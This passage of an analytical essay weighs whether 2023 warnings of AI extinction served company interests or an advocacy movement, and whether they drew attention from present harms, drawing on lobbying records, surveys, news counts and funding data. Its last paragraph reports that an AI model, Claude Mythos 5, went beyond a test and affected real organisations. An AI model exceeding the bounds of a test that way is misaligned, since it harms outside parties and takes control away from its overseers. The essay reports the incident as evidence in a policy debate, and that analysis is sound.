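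LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a commercial interest. Pineau told Heikkilä that a company that shares its technology gains "the ability to drive the way" others develop it. Strict rules on releasing models would have threatened that strategy, so Meta's executives had a reason to call the danger ridiculous. Judging the arguments by motive would therefore discredit both sides.

### What the companies lobbied for

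Lobbying is a better test of companies' motives than public statements, because laws can cost companies money. In May 2023 Sam Altman told US senators that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately urged European Union officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The high-risk label would have brought much stricter duties.

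California's 2024 bill SB 1047 addressed the dangers that the CAIS statement had raised. It would have required safety tests for the most expensive models and made developers legally liable for catastrophic harm. According to Bareis and colleagues, CAIS helped to draft it. Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, which argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for weaker pre-harm enforcement, won some changes, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September.

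A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI urged him to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

LeCun's theory fits this record badly. If OpenAI had wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, SB 1047 was an opportunity to get them, but the company opposed the bill. Burrell's version fits somewhat better, since a company can benefit from the reputation it gains by warning about extinction and still oppose any law based on that warning. But she also expected that rules about distant dangers would not interfere with companies' business, and the companies evidently thought SB 1047 would interfere with theirs.

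Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Its support for SB 53 could be sincere, and it could also reflect that a company already publishing safety plans loses little when the law requires them. Its draft of a federal bill leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. By then Anthropic had also filed to go public, which gives outsiders another reason to check its claims about its own models.

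### Organised advocacy

Another explanation is that a well-funded movement, centred on the overlapping communities of effective altruists and rationalists, spread the warnings. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many decided that preventing an AI disaster was a very good use of both. Rationalists, who gather on websites such as LessWrong, had discussed the danger for years. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders, and holds them responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. An essay in *Noema*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, claims that the idea spread because this movement gave it "money and access to power", not because experts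 broadly agreed.

Heaven's 2025 essay supplies much of the history that his first article lacked. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a research institute that soon devoted itself to preventing an AI catastrophe. The investor Peter Thiel was an early funder. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became one of the company's first big investors. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought similar ideas to readers such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

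This explains the spread of the idea better than profit does. It accounts for the years before there was much to sell, and for organisations like CAIS. It also suggests that the advocates and the companies were not always allies. In late 2023 Thiel reportedly complained to Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in the danger. But the movement had been active for two decades by 2023, so it can explain the sudden alarm of that spring only in combination with ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also doesn't account for Hinton, who said he changed his mind because of a comparison between digital models and brains. And funding from rich donors doesn't show that a danger is imaginary, since they have also paid for campaigns against malaria.

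### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Heaven's 2025 essay goes much further than his 2023 article. Writing in his own voice, he attacks the idea of AGI itself as well as the fear of extinction, and treats the promise of paradise and the threat of doom as two versions of the same myth.

Heaven compares AGI to a conspiracy theory because he thinks both can survive any failed prediction, promise a better future to those who see a hidden truth, and offer salvation. AGI has no agreed definition, and Shane Legg, who suggested the name, told Heaven that he hadn't had an especially clear one. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they postponed their predicted dates for AGI but kept believing in it. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking, told Heaven about a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided that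 the dead must have deserved it. Heaven ends by arguing that the heads of AI companies are behind the plot, since they benefit most from the myth.

Heaven admits that the comparison isn't perfect and says he does not mean to dismiss the field's real achievements. Mind Matters News approved of the essay. In an interview, Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everybody, that belief in AGI was an article of faith. Krueger called this "completely backwards" because he thought the sceptics were the ones denying the obvious.

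Krueger overstates his case, but the analogy has other problems. Conspiracy theorists claim that powerful people are hiding something, whereas AI companies openly and often say that they plan to build AGI. AI enthusiasts were also right to move their forecasts back after a disappointing model, while the immortalists did not revise their beliefs after a death. Heaven's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity is reasonable, since brilliant people can be hopeless at the piano. But a machine with uneven abilities could still be dangerous if it were good enough at hacking, persuasion and research.

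Later events have weakened the essay's case. Heaven scorned the idea that AI would one day be "good enough to start making better AI by itself". Just over a year later, outside evaluators were measuring how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of automation. These evaluations don't prove that AGI is close, let alone that it would be lethal, but they make it difficult to call the whole idea "unmoored from reality".

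One of Heaven's complaints has held up better. He wrote that people who took AGI for granted seemed to know something he didn't, and that nobody had been able to tell him what it was. METR's evaluators saw a great deal of private data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers.

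## Did talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Warnings about extinction could do damage even if everyone who gave them were sincere, because governments, newspapers and funders have limited time and money. In mid-2023, many critics thought that a hypothetical catastrophe was taking up resources needed to address present harms. This distraction claim is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it, but few of the people who argued about it that summer offered any.

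### The criticism in mid-2023

Three days after CAIS released its statement, Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, reported objections from several researchers and campaigners. Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow who studied algorithmic bias, told him that the "sci-fi narrative" about AI "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Wong wrote that governments could make companies document their training data, hold them responsible when a chatbot gives out false medical information, and enforce existing laws. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a nonprofit that opposed mass surveillance, pointed out that a shop that targets Black customers breaks civil-rights law, and saw no difference when an algorithm does the same. Wong thought such harms were easier to ignore because they fall mainly on marginalised people, whereas the end of civilisation would also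 hurt the privileged.

In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of DAIR said that talk of hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". Hendrycks told the magazine that it would be reckless to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them. His advice is sensible, but it doesn't answer Baker's point that the warnings distract people, whatever those giving them intend.

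In June the leaders of FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, published a statement that more than 250 other people signed. They wrote that their research had long anticipated harm from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", and they asked policymakers to use the tools that research had produced. VentureBeat contrasted the statement with the pause letter and the CAIS statement, and Heikkilä introduced the FAccT statement as a call to focus on current harms.

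But the FAccT statement mentions neither extinction nor distraction. Gebru, Raji, Burrell and Myers West signed it, and so did Critch, Krueger and a researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who also signed, quoted a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention". That August, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), a *Time* essay co-written by another signatory, Alan Chan, argued for discussing both. The statement is therefore poor evidence that AI ethics researchers as a group saw the two concerns as competing.

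A *Nature* editorial on 29 June was much blunter. It argued that fear of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build one, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that "doomsday talk" lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price's paper, a reply to this editorial, accepted that time and money are finite. He thought this was a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, since regulators will have to deal with both and early decisions about a technology can constrain later ones.

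These critics were making several claims at once:

- the public worries less about present harms
- journalists cover present harms less
- funders give less money to people who work on present harms
- lawmakers and regulators do less about present harms

Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, people might keep worrying about biased hiring software while ministers spend their time on superintelligence.

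In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the complaint into an argument with explicit premises. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

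Swoboda and colleagues found most of the links in the distraction argument missing. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT explained both the investment and the alarm more simply. They also noted that tobacco and energy executives had dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. They conceded that some distraction is possible, because people worried about different risks would spend the same money differently. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do little to prevent a loss of control.

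Their conclusion that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported" is fair, but the claim could still be true. ChatGPT made almost every subject connected with AI more popular, so attention to present harms could have grown after May 2023 but by less than it would have without the warnings. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, which is a problem for nearly all the evidence. It may also matter that Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

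### An infinite cost

Joelle Pineau told Heikkilä that people who fear extinction treat it as infinitely bad. If she is right, that fear could crowd out every other concern, even among people trying to be rational.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths. Air pollution contributes to about 6 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of all deaths, so it would take about 13 years to reach the same total. If the 1% chance is spread over a century, the expected loss is 800,000 deaths a year, which is well below the number from air pollution.

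The comparison no longer works if extinction is treated as infinitely bad, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would outweigh air pollution and every other finite harm. It would also be exactly as bad as a 50% chance, so making AI safer would be pointless unless the risk fell to zero. People who campaign for safety tests can't consistently believe this, since tests only reduce the risk.

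Price would accept an extinction risk of roughly one in 10 million, which comes to 800 expected deaths with eight billion lives at stake. He therefore doesn't treat extinction as infinitely bad, since that would make any risk intolerable.

Pineau has a better case against longtermists who count everyone who might ever be born. If extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected loss of 100 million lives, more than the 80 million above. That loss is finite, but so large that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs almost any present harm. Still, someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone in the next few decades arrives at 400 million expected deaths without counting anyone unborn, so Pineau would do better to dispute the 5%.

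### What the public worries about

The best test of public concern is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in topic but not in style.

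Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But every group in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

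One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no drop. An experiment that size should have detected one if such headlines strongly and reliably distracted readers from immediate harms.

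However, reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for months. The main results also come from separate ratings, so a participant could rate both kinds of harm highly without choosing between them, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes was careful to claim only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

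Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 study by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to AI safety than to AI ethics. Grunewald looked for signs of this distraction in several places, including Google searches from January 2022 on. To separate the effect of the extinction warnings from general excitement about AI, Grunewald used a statistical model in which interest in AI drives searches both for existential risk and for present harms and the people who study them.

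For ten of the 14 topics, the estimated effect of interest in existential risk was indistinguishable from zero. It was positive for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. It was negative for "copyright", a subject that extends far beyond AI, and very slightly negative for "AI ethics". Grunewald called this weak evidence because factors missing from the model could have affected the searches.

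Several critics of the warnings, including Bender and Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster during or after the alarm of spring 2023, so the alarm did not silence them. This growth may not show much about attention to present harms, because some of the new followers were probably interested in the argument about extinction.

### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It uses a language model to find articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. This left 16,312 articles, each of which could count in more than one category.

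| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and politics | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including mental health and over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material and hate speech | 8.29% |
| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

Societal risks appeared seven times as often as existential ones. Anyone who thought in 2023 that the press covered little except doomsday was probably remembering a few very prominent stories. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, and left-leaning ones in 6.8%.

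Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so several important newspapers may be missing. The language model also often disagreed with human coders about the exact category, although they kept only the categories it was reasonably good at spotting. The more serious limit for the distraction claim is that they combined almost three years of coverage into one figure. Extinction could have pushed other stories aside in June 2023 and vanished by August without changing the overall percentages much. The percentages also don't distinguish a front-page story from a passing mention.

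### Who gets the money

Grunewald found in the records of two large American foundations that the best-known AI ethics organisations were not struggling to raise funds, which suggests that the warnings had not drawn money away from the field. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1 million over three. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say when they would spend it.

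Grunewald pointed out that foundations can take months to approve a grant, so a change of priorities might not have shown up yet. The sample is also tiny and covers funders already committed to AI ethics. A young researcher choosing between a grant in AI safety and an unfunded project on hiring software would not appear in it. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for a few leading groups, but not a gradual shift of money and talent towards AI safety.

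### What lawmakers do

Whittaker worried most about the effect on regulation, telling Wong that a "ghost story" was being used to "hijack attention" from the problem regulators needed to solve. Myers West had told Heaven of a similar concern about policymakers who saw AI as a matter of security.

Lawmakers kept working on present harms while warnings of extinction were at their height. About two weeks after the CAIS statement, the European Parliament approved its draft of the AI Act. According to Heikkilä, the draft would have banned predictive policing and real-time biometric identification in public spaces. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is stronger evidence, because his administration issued it after the warnings, whereas European officials had been working on the AI Act since well before ChatGPT. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini,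 the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive".

Swoboda and colleagues also cite California, where Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. Newsom argued that a law aimed at the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians were preoccupied with extinction. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and its protections against present harms ended even though attention to extinction had fallen.

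The UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is the strongest evidence that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues accept this reasoning and compare the event to a climate summit, which prioritises global warming over local air pollution. Grunewald was less comfortable with the agenda and counted it as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms.

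Grunewald seems right about the agenda. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so a session on losing control of AI takes the place of one on something else. But those sessions might not have gone to discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. The British government cited the existential danger when it announced the summit, and might not have held one otherwise.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The Lords also accepted that a catastrophe could not be ruled out. The article argues that even the usual focus on immediate harms does not properly describe the harm AI could do in the global South, and it cites earlier misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

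The surveys and the news count cannot show whether talk of extinction drew regulators' attention away from present harms. None of the studies above examined the evidence needed to show that: how officials spent their time before and after May 2023, which investigations they dropped, and why.

### After the first alarm

Extinction did not hold the public's attention for long. Grunewald found that searches for existential risk had fallen back later in 2023. In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues concluded that campaigns built around existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization". They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives. Public concern rose when people heard about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted the public to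 take part in governing AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the power of a frightening message. If they are right, talk of extinction does little to distract people from present harms, which hold their interest better.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought extinction back into the news, along with the claim that it distracts from present harms. That year, Lennard accused technology executives of obscuring harms that included data centres. Environmental damage had received little coverage. Among the articles that Allaham and colleagues analysed, about a quarter as many mentioned it as mentioned existential risk. But jobs, politics and privacy received far more coverage than extinction, so extinction stories are unlikely to be the reason environmental damage received so little.

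The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi may be a poor guide to this second wave. Their participants read about catastrophe in 2024, when it was almost entirely a prediction, and real incidents may hold people's attention for longer. Incidents also make the two kinds of risk harder to separate. When Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a test and affected real organisations, it caused a present problem and gave evidence about loss of control, so a regulator investigating the incident would be working on both.
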